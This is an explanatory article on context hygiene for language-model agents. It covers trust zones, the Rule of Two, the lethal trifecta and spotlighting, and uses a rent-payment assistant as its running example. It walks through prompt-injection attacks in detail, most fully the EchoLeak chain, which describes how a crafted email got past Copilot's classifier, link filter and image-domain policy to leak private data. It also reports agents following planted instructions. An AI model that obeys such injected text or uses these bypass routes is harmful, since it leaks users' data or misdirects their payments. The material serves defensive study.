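# Context hygiene for language-model agents: separating trusted from untrusted text, giving only what the task needs, and keeping it current

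## What an agent's context holds and who wrote each part

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching an inbox or making a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. The model bases each choice on its context, which is all the text it receives for that decision: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the output of earlier actions, summaries and stored notes. Several people wrote these parts at different times, and some of them may be strangers to the user. Context hygiene is the practice of controlling this text so that a stranger's sentence or an outdated figure does not determine where the agent sends money.

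### The agent loop

Developers call the software around the model the harness. It runs a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context. It puts together the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools the model may use, any stored notes, and the user's request.
2. The model reads all of it and produces text. The text is either an answer to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments: search the inbox for "rent", say.
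3. The harness runs the tool. The model has no hands of its own. It can only write a request, which the harness carries out or refuses.
4. The harness appends the tool result, meaning whatever the tool returned, to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and proposes the next step. The loop ends when it writes an answer instead of a tool call.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical agent as one that receives a request in plain language, uses a model to turn it into planned actions, and carries them out with tools.

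The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except this text. A sentence that came in with the first search is still there several steps later, when the model is about to propose a payment, unless the harness has removed it. Step 3 is the last point at which software can stop a bad decision. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and elsewhere, calls this point the action boundary and argues that security rules belong there, in code that checks every action regardless of why the model proposed it.

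### Why the parts blur

The harness uses role labels to show whether text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and delimiters such as tags or quotation marks to show where a document begins and ends. But a language model processes its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the labels and delimiters are also tokens in that sequence.

Databases once had a similar problem, which prepared statements largely solved. With a prepared statement, a program sends the database a command with gaps in it and supplies the values separately. The database parses the command before any value arrives, so if a customer enters a deletion command as a surname, the database stores it as text and doesn't run it. A language model has no such stage. It uses all the tokens in its context together to compute how likely each possible next token is. Training can give text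 under the developer's label more weight than text under a tool's label, but that is a learned tendency, and other text in the context can outweigh it.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected instructions aimed at AI systems from real web pages and ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing such instructions. When the models received the page as plain text, compliance with the planted instructions peaked at 8%, among the smaller models. When the page kept its structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

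How much a label affects a model also depends on what else the model has read. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) put instructions into HTTP headers, which a web server sends with a page but a browser never shows. Three of Anthropic's Claude models, running in the coding agent Claude Code, found the instructions and by default did not act on them. When the user's prompt told the models to follow the site's directions, they followed the instructions in 7 of 9 runs. The sample is small, and the user had in a sense authorised the site. Still, the headers came from the same outside source in both cases, and a sentence elsewhere in the context changed whether the models acted on them.

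*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit delimiters. It conjectures, without proof, that they will always get past any separation that relies on the model. A designer who accepts this will still use labels and delimiters for whatever protection they add, but will base any security guarantee on a mechanism that doesn't rely on the model.

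### Paying the rent

The example used throughout is a user whose assistant can search email, read a bank balance, make payments and send messages. At 9:00 on the first of the month, after the assistant has spent an hour sorting bills, the user types "pay this month's rent". The landlord usually emails the amount. By 9:02 the context looks like this.

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | How far it deserves trust | When the harness read it |
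| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt: pay only from the current account | The developer | High | 8:00, at the start of the session |
| User's request: pay this month's rent | The user | High, as a statement of what the user wants | 9:00 |
| Sender field of the email: the landlord's name and address | The sender's mail software; the receiving server may check the address | Middling: anyone can type any display name | 9:01 |
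| Email body: an amount and an account number | Whoever sent the email | Low | 9:01 |
| Earlier summary: what happened while sorting bills | The model, out of everything it had read by then | No higher than the least reliable text that went into it | 8:50, covering material from 8:00 onwards |
| Memory note: rent is €1,150, due on the 1st | The model, in a session last March | Depends on what the model was reading in March | 8:00, but seven months old |
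| Account balance: €1,900 | The bank's system | High | 8:05, before a card payment of €900 |

The email body is the row that matters most for security, because a stranger could have written it. The task also needs this row if the rent has changed. Untrusted text is text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. The term describes where the text came from, and most untrusted text was written in good faith.

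The summary and the memory note are harder to attribute. The model wrote both, so they look like the assistant's own knowledge, but either may contain a sentence from an outsider's email. The summary comes from compaction, in which a harness replaces the earlier part of a long session with a shorter account written by a model. A memory note can remain in storage after the session that produced it ends.

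The bank balance came from a trustworthy source and was correct at 8:05, but it is out of date by 9:02. The account then holds €1,000, so the rent payment will fail.

The table's second column is a rough form of provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of text and how it reached the context. Most harnesses keep little of this record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with web browsers, which can usually identify the address each script on a page came from and restrict the script accordingly. The source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish, and the paper gives this as one reason browser protections do not carry over to agents.

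A designer who knows the provenance of each piece of text can divide the system into trust zones. Everything in a trust zone has the same level of trust and may move to another zone only under a rule. For example, the inbox could be one zone and the payment tool another, with a rule that an account number moves from the inbox to the payment tool only if the user has paid that account before.

Security engineers divide trust into integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is how far one can rely on a value, given who could have influenced it, and confidentiality is who may see it. The user's balance has high integrity and is private. The account number in the email body has low integrity and isn't very secret. An attacker who writes that email may want the rent to go to another account, which breaches integrity, or may want the assistant to send the user's balance to an outside address, which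 breaches confidentiality. A defence can stop one and miss the other. For example, an assistant that can't send messages or open links will have trouble leaking the balance, but it can still pay the wrong person.

### Indirect prompt injection and the least trusted input

Suppose the email body contains, below the amount, a sentence addressed to the assistant. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack placed in material the agent reads to make it act against its user's intention. It is called "indirect" because the attacker is not the person typing to the model. Andrews traces the term to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack may work without any direct input from the user. An assistant that sorts new mail every morning would be exposed in this way.

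A model that has read such an email deserves no more trust than the least trusted input it has received, according to *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 Black Hat talk by Brauchler, who leads AI security work at the consultancy NCC Group. His example is a shopping assistant whose user asks about the weather. The weather service's reply contains a forecast and an instruction to buy many copies of a book. Because the assistant has a purchasing tool, the weather service in effect has one too. Reformatting the reply as structured data does not restore trust, and neither does having a second model check it for attacks, since that model reads the same text and is vulnerable in the same way.

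Brauchler's rule makes more sense as a design rule than as a prediction, since models in the trials of Khodayari and colleagues ignored planted instructions more than nine times in ten. The harness cannot identify in advance which email will work, so it should give the model only the powers it would give the email's author. In Brauchler's scheme, the tools change with the context. A model that has read only the developer's prompt may restart a server, but it loses that tool once application data from outsiders comes in. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state nearly the same principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes or discloses something.

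Read strictly, the principle forbids paying the rent, because the payment is a highly consequential action and the amount comes from an untrusted email. The agent could ask the user to confirm the payment, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions. It could also commit to a list of actions before reading any email. Their example is an assistant that must send the day's schedule to the user's boss. With the plan already settled, an injection in the calendar cannot add a step, but it can still rewrite the body of the message. Similarly, an injection in the landlord's email cannot change the plan "read the landlord's email, then pay", but it can still supply the attacker's account number.

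### Four measures and two problems

Context hygiene has four measures. Separation by trust keeps untrusted text away from consequential decisions, or lets it influence them only under a rule. Minimisation excludes or removes from the context whatever the current step does not need. Provenance labels each piece of text with its source, which software can check before an action. Re-reading fetches a fact again just before the agent acts on it.

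These measures address two largely unrelated problems in an agent's context. The first is hostile text, which somebody wrote to misdirect the agent. The second is text that is irrelevant, wrong or old but has no attacker behind it, such as the memory note with a rent figure from March, the balance from before the card payment, or the forty emails about a broken boiler that turned up in the search for "rent".

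A measure that works on one of these problems may do nothing for the other. Separating text by trust doesn't catch the stale balance, because it came from the bank, and re-reading a forged email returns the same forged email. Minimisation most plainly helps with both problems. Leaving out the boiler emails gives the model less to get wrong and an attacker fewer places to put an attack. Deleting text from the context can also remove an attack after it has arrived. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a car dealer's chatbot that turns a customer's request into a database query. The harness then deletes the customer's words before the model writes the quote, so any demand for a discount slipped into the request is no longer in the context.

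### How researchers test a defence

Much of the evidence on hostile text comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks. Each test gives an agent a set of simulated tools and an ordinary job to do with them. In the attack runs, a tool result also contains a planted instruction with some goal of the attacker's. The benchmark then checks what the agent actually did, and from this come two measures:

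- utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly;
- attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached.

Attack success rate and utility have to be read together, because an agent that refuses everything scores zero on both. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who compared their own training method, PIPETTE, with PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags as suspicious. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks because the discarded documents were the ones the agent needed. A rent assistant with this problem would avoid paying the thief but would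 also fail to pay the landlord.

Test results also depend on which attacks the tester uses. A fixed collection of known attacks shows only whether a defence stops those attacks. Real attackers can find out what defence they face, design around it and try again, and a test that copies this behaviour uses an adaptive attack. In the same study, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents in less than 0.5% of attempts, while attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries broke into up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked there on an unprotected model, so the gap between the two figures overstates the effect of adaptation alone. The second figure is still closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

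An attacker who keeps trying can be likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt rarely works. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 71% when *p* is 0.5% and *n* is 250. Real attempts are far from independent, since an agent that resists one wording tends to resist its near copies. Even so, the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can send 250 emails.

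The study also gives readers reason to be wary of large test sets. It retrained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on successful attacks found by two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both versions. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version with the larger training set in 19 of 40 tasks and the version with the smaller set in 11. The study attributes this at least partly to the more productive tool rewording the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. A model tested against thousands of attacks may therefore have faced only a few distinct ones.

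### How common injections are on the web

The best evidence of how often an agent will encounter an attack comes from scans of the public web, since benchmarks only measure what happens once it does. In a scan published in April 2026, Google researchers searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. Most hits were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had a model sort the hits by intent and then checked the results by hand. The remaining hits were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files.

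Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google did not give the underlying count, so the absolute increase could be large or small. The archive also leaves out most social media. The security company Forcepoint released its own findings the same week, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling, and one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. By July, the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text that tried to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

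Absolute numbers come from Khodayari and colleagues, whose data are slightly older than Google's. They searched about half of the October 2025 crawl, some 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and the sites' own operators had written about 80% of the injections. The search also relied on known phrases, so it would have missed attacks worded differently.

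Andrews later examined the HTTP headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites sending headers meant for AI systems, nearly all of which pointed the agent to another resource. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, 22 of them pranks. Because she examined only headers, her figures cannot show whether Google's 32% rise has continued.

Together, these scans suggest that an agent browsing random pages will rarely encounter an injection, and that most of the ones it does encounter will be clumsy. I would not assume the same about the rent assistant.

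It is exposed through email, which web crawlers don't reach, and an attacker who writes to one tenant about one payment has far more to gain than a prankster with a web page. Injections seem to be more common where the writer expects a machine to read the text and could profit from its decision. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study in which roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés contained hidden injections, more than a thousand times the rate in the web pages.

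Tools also bring text into the context, since their descriptions are there from the first step of the loop. Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools through a common protocol. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the servers Ox had flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. The share among all servers must be lower. But if a user installs a server containing one of these attacks, the hostile text is in the agent's context before any email arrives.

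## EchoLeak: an outsider's email read beside private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send an employee one email and later receive private data that Copilot had gathered to answer that employee's questions. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The fullest account is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), in which the team that found the flaw explains the attack step by step.

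### Four links and the boundary missing at each

Only employees can query Copilot, so the attacker could not prompt it directly. But Copilot searches the employee's mailbox along with OneDrive storage, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and anyone can add text to the mailbox by sending an email.

The email first had to pass Microsoft's classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them away from Copilot. The researchers worded the email as ordinary instructions to its recipient and did not mention AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, because a colleague could write the same thing. In his account, the classifier was also the only thing that treated outside mail differently from the company's own documents. There was no separate trust zone for outside mail, so an email that passed the classifier was searchable on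 the same terms as an internal file.

Next, the employee asked Copilot something, perhaps about parental leave. Copilot searched for relevant passages and placed them in the model's context. Systems of this kind usually cut long documents into pieces and fetch the pieces closest in meaning to the question, so the researchers wrote one long email that touched on many workplace subjects. Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's search works, but in the demonstration Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Copilot chose passages by relevance alone, with no rule to keep an outsider's text out of the same context as internal documents.

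The model then read everything together, including the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and put it in a web address in the answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files on its behalf. An outside email should be able to influence what Copilot reports about that email, but here nothing limited which data it could affect, so it also determined what Copilot did with the rest of the context.

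Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing links. A user would still have to click a link, so the researchers used that format to have the model produce an image instead. Browsers load images automatically, and the request included the image's address, which contained the stolen data.

Another control allowed Copilot's web page to load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own. The researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain that would fetch any outside address for any caller. The browser could therefore send its request to the Teams service without breaking the policy, and the service then contacted the attacker's server. The policy checked only the browser's request, so there was no check on where the data finally went.

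The leak could include anything in the model's context: the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names. The email also contained wording that kept Copilot from citing it as a source. *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that the employee would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

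### Severity, repair and victims

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). According to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component into resources under another authority, and that it caused a small loss of integrity. The national database recorded neither. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high and found that an attack needed no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft's assessment seems closer to what Ravia describes, since the chain was meant to reach data that the sender of an email had no right to see.

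Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from external content. They add that the patches reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts.

Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Ravia. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reports Microsoft's statement that no bad actor had reached sensitive user data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. A victim would have been unlikely to notice the attack, so Microsoft's assurance depends mostly on what it could see in its own systems.

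Aim presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, but Willison (2025), a blogger who coined the term "prompt injection", called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In those attacks, a planted instruction made a model put private data into a link. Ravia answers that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or strongly limited what the attacker could steal. EchoLeak needed only an employee who used Copilot normally.

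Microsoft has since catalogued other information-disclosure flaws in Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from that October, also rated 9.3 and with no known exploitation. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another, which the company also fixed without customers having to do anything. The flaws had similar outcomes but may have worked in different ways.

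Reddy and Gujral argue for sorting sources into tiers and answering each question from a single tier, internal by default, with outside mail included only when the user asks for it. They write that this design would stop EchoLeak, because Copilot would never use an unknown sender's email to answer a question about an internal project. However, Copilot would sometimes miss a relevant email from a customer or supplier.

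The two researchers' own table of defences is less favourable to separating text by source. It lists separation as not applicable to automatic image loading and as failing against data theft that needs no click, but lists strict limits on what the client may load as succeeding against both. This is probably because separation doesn't stop images from loading and would protect the data only while the separation held. The researchers worked from public material and tested none of the defences, so the table is best read as their reasoning about where each one applies.

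### The lethal trifecta

Microsoft's defences each checked for a sign of an attack, such as suspicious wording, a link or an unapproved domain. Two rules published later in 2025 instead limit which trust zones can be combined in one agent, based on what the agent can do.

Five days after the disclosure, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

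- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally.

The advice is never to combine untrusted text, access to private data, and a way to send data out in one agent. Untrusted text can steer the model, so an attacker would then need only the right wording to extract secrets. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, however persuasive the wording is.

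Willison rejects attack detection as an alternative. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but in web security, he writes, 95% is a failing grade. He adds that vendors have usually fixed flaws of this type by blocking the channel through which data could leave. That works when one vendor makes the whole product, but it doesn't help a user who connects tools from several sources, because no single vendor sees the combination. A single tool can also provide the dangerous combination. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes.

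Copilot had all three capabilities, though a list of its tools would not have shown the third. It could read private files and a stranger's email. It could not send email, but the software that displayed its answers gave it a way to communicate externally. A designer who applies the trifecta therefore has to account for everything that happens to the model's output, including how a chat window displays an image.

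The rent assistant from the previous section fails the test because it reads email from anyone, sees the bank balance and sends messages. Removing the messaging tool wouldn't fix this, because the payment tool can also communicate. A bank transfer carries a reference line, so a hijacked assistant could write the balance there and send one euro to the attacker. If the developer also hid the balance and every other private detail, there would be nothing worth leaking and the trifecta would no longer apply, but the assistant could still pay the wrong account. That is a failure of integrity, which Willison's rule mostly doesn't address because it is about confidentiality.

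### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published at the end of October, builds on the trifecta and on an older rule for Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
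- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Both B and C are broader than their counterparts in the trifecta. A bank account is a sensitive system even if the agent can't read the balance, and a payment changes state even if it discloses nothing, so the rule covers the misdirected rent. An agent that needs all three properties should act only with a person's approval or some other reliable check, unless it can start a new session with an empty context.

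Meta works through a similar case, in which a spam message contains instructions for an email bot to forward the user's inbox. The developer can limit the bot to mail from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Alternatively, the developer can let the bot write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft, which restricts C. The three options look like this for Copilot and the rent assistant.

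| What the designer removes | Copilot | Rent assistant | Harm still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: untrusted input | Answers only from text written inside the company | Reads mail only from approved senders | An attacker takes over an approved account; an old figure leads to a wrong payment |
| B: sensitive access | Sees no company files or mail | Sees no balance and cannot pay | The agent sends a stranger's false message to other people |
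| C: state change and communication | Shows answers that cannot load or link to anything outside | Shows the amount and account number, and the user pays | The user believes a false answer and acts on it |

Without B, both assistants could barely do their jobs. For Copilot, the practical options are to keep outside email out of most answers or to block the routes by which data could leave. The rent assistant may need an email to do its task, so the natural choice is to restrict C and let the user make the payment.

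The last column bears on a valid objection, that an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. If the assistant displays the attacker's account number and the user types it into the bank's website, the user loses the month's rent, just as if the assistant had paid. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes", which is fair for a wrong restaurant address but hard to accept for a wrong account number.

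Harm also happens without an attacker. Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks*, a vendor's blog post and so not a neutral source, describes an incident at Meta. An engineer followed an AI agent's bad advice, thinking a qualified colleague had written it, and for two hours employees had access to sensitive company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta confirmed that nobody had exploited the exposure.

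The objection is right about the diagram that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, which labels every overlap of two properties "Safe" and only the overlap of all three "Danger". Meta's text makes a weaker claim. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, says that it doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. On that reading, the rule is a minimum that a bad design can still meet, and a design that breaks it needs a further safeguard.

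A more practical weakness is that the rule describes agents and sessions, while the danger is often in a single value passed between them. Suppose the developer splits the rent task so that one session reads the landlord's email without access to the bank, and a second pays without access to email. Each session has at most two of the properties, but the second still needs the amount and account number. If the first session supplies them in a written note, the note can include the attacker's words, and the second session is then processing untrusted input. The split helps only if the sessions are connected by something that restricts what gets through, such as software that passes on only an amount between €1,000 and €1,300 and an account the user has paid before.

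Meta permits a similar change within one session. An agent may browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. It must lose this ability first because whatever it read on the web is still in its context.

### Chrome's site sets

Google has put zones of this kind into a consumer product. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) described how Google intended to confine Chrome's Gemini agent, which can click and type on websites for the user.

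Browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port in a web address, and a script from one origin cannot read a page from another. An agent bypasses this policy without exploiting a bug in the browser when it reads one page, keeps the content in its context and types it into another page. Many tasks require this. In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients from a recipe on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. But an agent controlled by an attacker could do the same with a bank statement, because it works in a browser where the user is logged in.

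Google's design gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. Data from a readable site can go only to a writable one. The browser hides embedded frames from the model if they come from an origin outside both sets, as advertisements often do. The design combines separation with minimisation, and it resembles AirGapAgent, a research design that gives an agent only the personal data its task needs.

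The agent can propose a new site, but a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The gating function does not read web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. A separate check allows web addresses that the model wrote itself only if they are known and public. This check is meant to block the method EchoLeak used, which was to write private data into a web address.

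A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action after the agent plans it and before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered page content, and approves the action only if it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model tries again, and after several rejections it can hand control back to the user. Parker cites CaMeL, a research system whose planner never reads untrusted text, as one of the inspirations. Chrome's planner does read web pages, which can mislead it, so the critic is meant to catch any bad actions that result.

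Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent is supposed to pause for permission or leave the last step to the user. The design uses these checks to handle tasks that have all three of Meta's properties.

Suppose the user asks this agent to pay the rent using a webmail site and a bank's site. The gate adds the webmail site to the readable set and the bank's site to the writable set. If an email with injected instructions tells the agent to post the balance on a forum, the gate should refuse, because the forum is in neither set and has nothing to do with rent.

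If the email merely contains the wrong account number, the sets of permitted sites don't help, because the agent may read the site the number comes from and type into the site where it goes. A critic that sees only the outline of the action has little basis for rejecting it, since the user did want the payment form filled in. The remaining protection is the user's confirmation, which works only if the user checks the account number against another source.

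Origins are also too coarse to prevent the mixing that made EchoLeak possible. In webmail, a stranger's email and the user's private correspondence come from the same site, so the browser treats them as one zone.

### What tests of agentic browsers found

Parker states that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so the design's limit on reading was not yet in force. Parker gives no date for adding it. Google also offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's boundaries.

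In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner independently tested seven browser agents on purpose-built web pages at the University of Washington (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). When they asked Chrome's agent to summarise a page, it included text from embedded frames belonging to another origin. This is consistent with a version without a read-only set. The agent needed the user's permission to read other tabs.

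Roesner and Kohlbrenner also checked whether the agent could send such text anywhere. Auto Browse, a feature that arrived in late January, had recently enabled it to type into pages at the user's request. Chrome therefore had the preconditions for theft across sites. But the agent refused a simple instruction planted in a page, so an attacker would still have needed a better injection, which the researchers had not tried to write. They completed the theft only in the Agent Mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

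They conclude that the separation between websites in browsers like these is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. They also question Google's gate, because Google hasn't explained how it judges relevance or how well that judgement resists malicious input. Google acknowledged their report and gave what they call a thoughtful response. In guidance updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner still placed Chrome with Gemini among the more powerful and riskier browsers.

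Site sets also don't protect against attacks that don't come from a website. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) cites CVE-2026-0628, a flaw that could let a browser extension with basic permissions hijack Chrome's Gemini panel and reach the camera, the microphone and local files.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests on five other agentic browsers, so their results can't show whether Chrome has changed since February. On mostly synthetic pages, an agent first handled private data on one site and then did an ordinary task on another, where an attacker had planted an instruction. With the open-source browser BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, hand-written attacks moved the data from one site to the other in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites.

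Some data leaked without an attacker. When one site embedded another in a frame and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the page into a text box, the embedded site's data ended up in the box every time. A read-only set that hid unrelated frames would prevent this leak. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no planted instruction.

They then added a guard to BrowserOS that labels data with its origin, keeps the labels as the model processes the data, and asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into another. Violations fell to zero, while running time rose by 2% to 6% and utility did not drop significantly. The guard caught the transfers in the benchmark, but users might still approve bad ones, and an approved transfer no longer counts as a violation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did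 not reliably notice or act on security warnings, and behaved less securely when prompted often. An agent that shops across several sites would produce many such prompts, nearly all of them about harmless transfers.

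## Spotlighting: marking untrusted text inside one context

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, keeps all the text in one context. The harness changes how the untrusted part looks so that the model can tell it from the rest. Unlike Chrome's site sets and Meta's Rule of Two, spotlighting doesn't limit what the agent can reach. It also takes less work to add. The developer makes a small change to the harness and adds a few sentences to the system prompt, without needing access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

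### Three ways to mark a document

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three variants in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. In each one, the harness alters the document before placing it in the context. The system prompt describes the alteration and tells the model not to obey instructions in text altered this way. The table shows how each variant changes an email that reads "Rent is due", with results for GPT-3.5 Turbo unless it names another model. Without a defence, between 50% and 60% of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded.

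| Variant | What the model receives | Attack success rate | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delimiting: symbols before and after the text | `<<Rent is due>>` | About 30% | Not reported |
| Datamarking: a symbol in every gap between words | `Rent^is^due` | 3.1% when summarising, 8.0% when answering questions | None found on four benchmarks |
| Encoding: the whole text in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits | `UmVudCBpcyBkdWU=` | 0.0% when summarising, 1.8% when answering questions | Large loss; little or none on most benchmarks with GPT-4 |

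Each of the 1,000 test documents contained a version of the same simple attack, which told the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. Hines and colleagues counted the attack as successful only if the model replied with the keyword alone, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. The models had no tools, so the rates measure how often a model abandoned a summary, which may differ from how often an agent would follow an injected instruction to make a payment.

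The marks added protection beyond the warning in the system prompt. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore instructions in the document but didn't mark the text, the attack success rate barely changed.

The low rates for encoding are harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo was bad at decoding base64, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell sharply. A model that can't read a document properly will also miss some of the instructions in it, so some of the protection may have come from poor comprehension. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and at least datamarking for the others.

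They also assume that the attacker has read the system prompt and so can type the closing delimiter into the email and continue as if outside it. They therefore advise against delimiting. Datamarking has a simpler weakness, because text without spaces gets no marks. To fix this, they suggest putting the marks at random positions and drawing a new marker for every call to the model. If the marker has five characters from a set of 30, an attacker has one chance in 30^5, or about 24 million, of guessing it.

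A secret marker prevents an attacker from counterfeiting the boundary around untrusted text, but it doesn't protect against false information inside that boundary. If an email gives the wrong account number for a rent payment, the model will still use it, even with every word marked, because it needs an account number to pay the rent. A forged record inside a tool result can mislead the model in the same way. The marks are also lost when compaction replaces the marked text with a summary.

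Spotlighting may not work by telling the model where text came from. Hines and colleagues say they don't know why it helps. Google tested a version on Gemini that put a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of each email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If that holds for other models, spotlighting works more by scrambling the attack than by labelling it, and an attacker could look for wording that still works when scrambled.

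### Moving the boundary into the model

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices. People who could imitate the tones made free calls until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues wanted a similar separation for language models but saw no straightforward way to build it with the architectures of the time. Other researchers have tried to get closer to that separation by changing how the model is trained or built.

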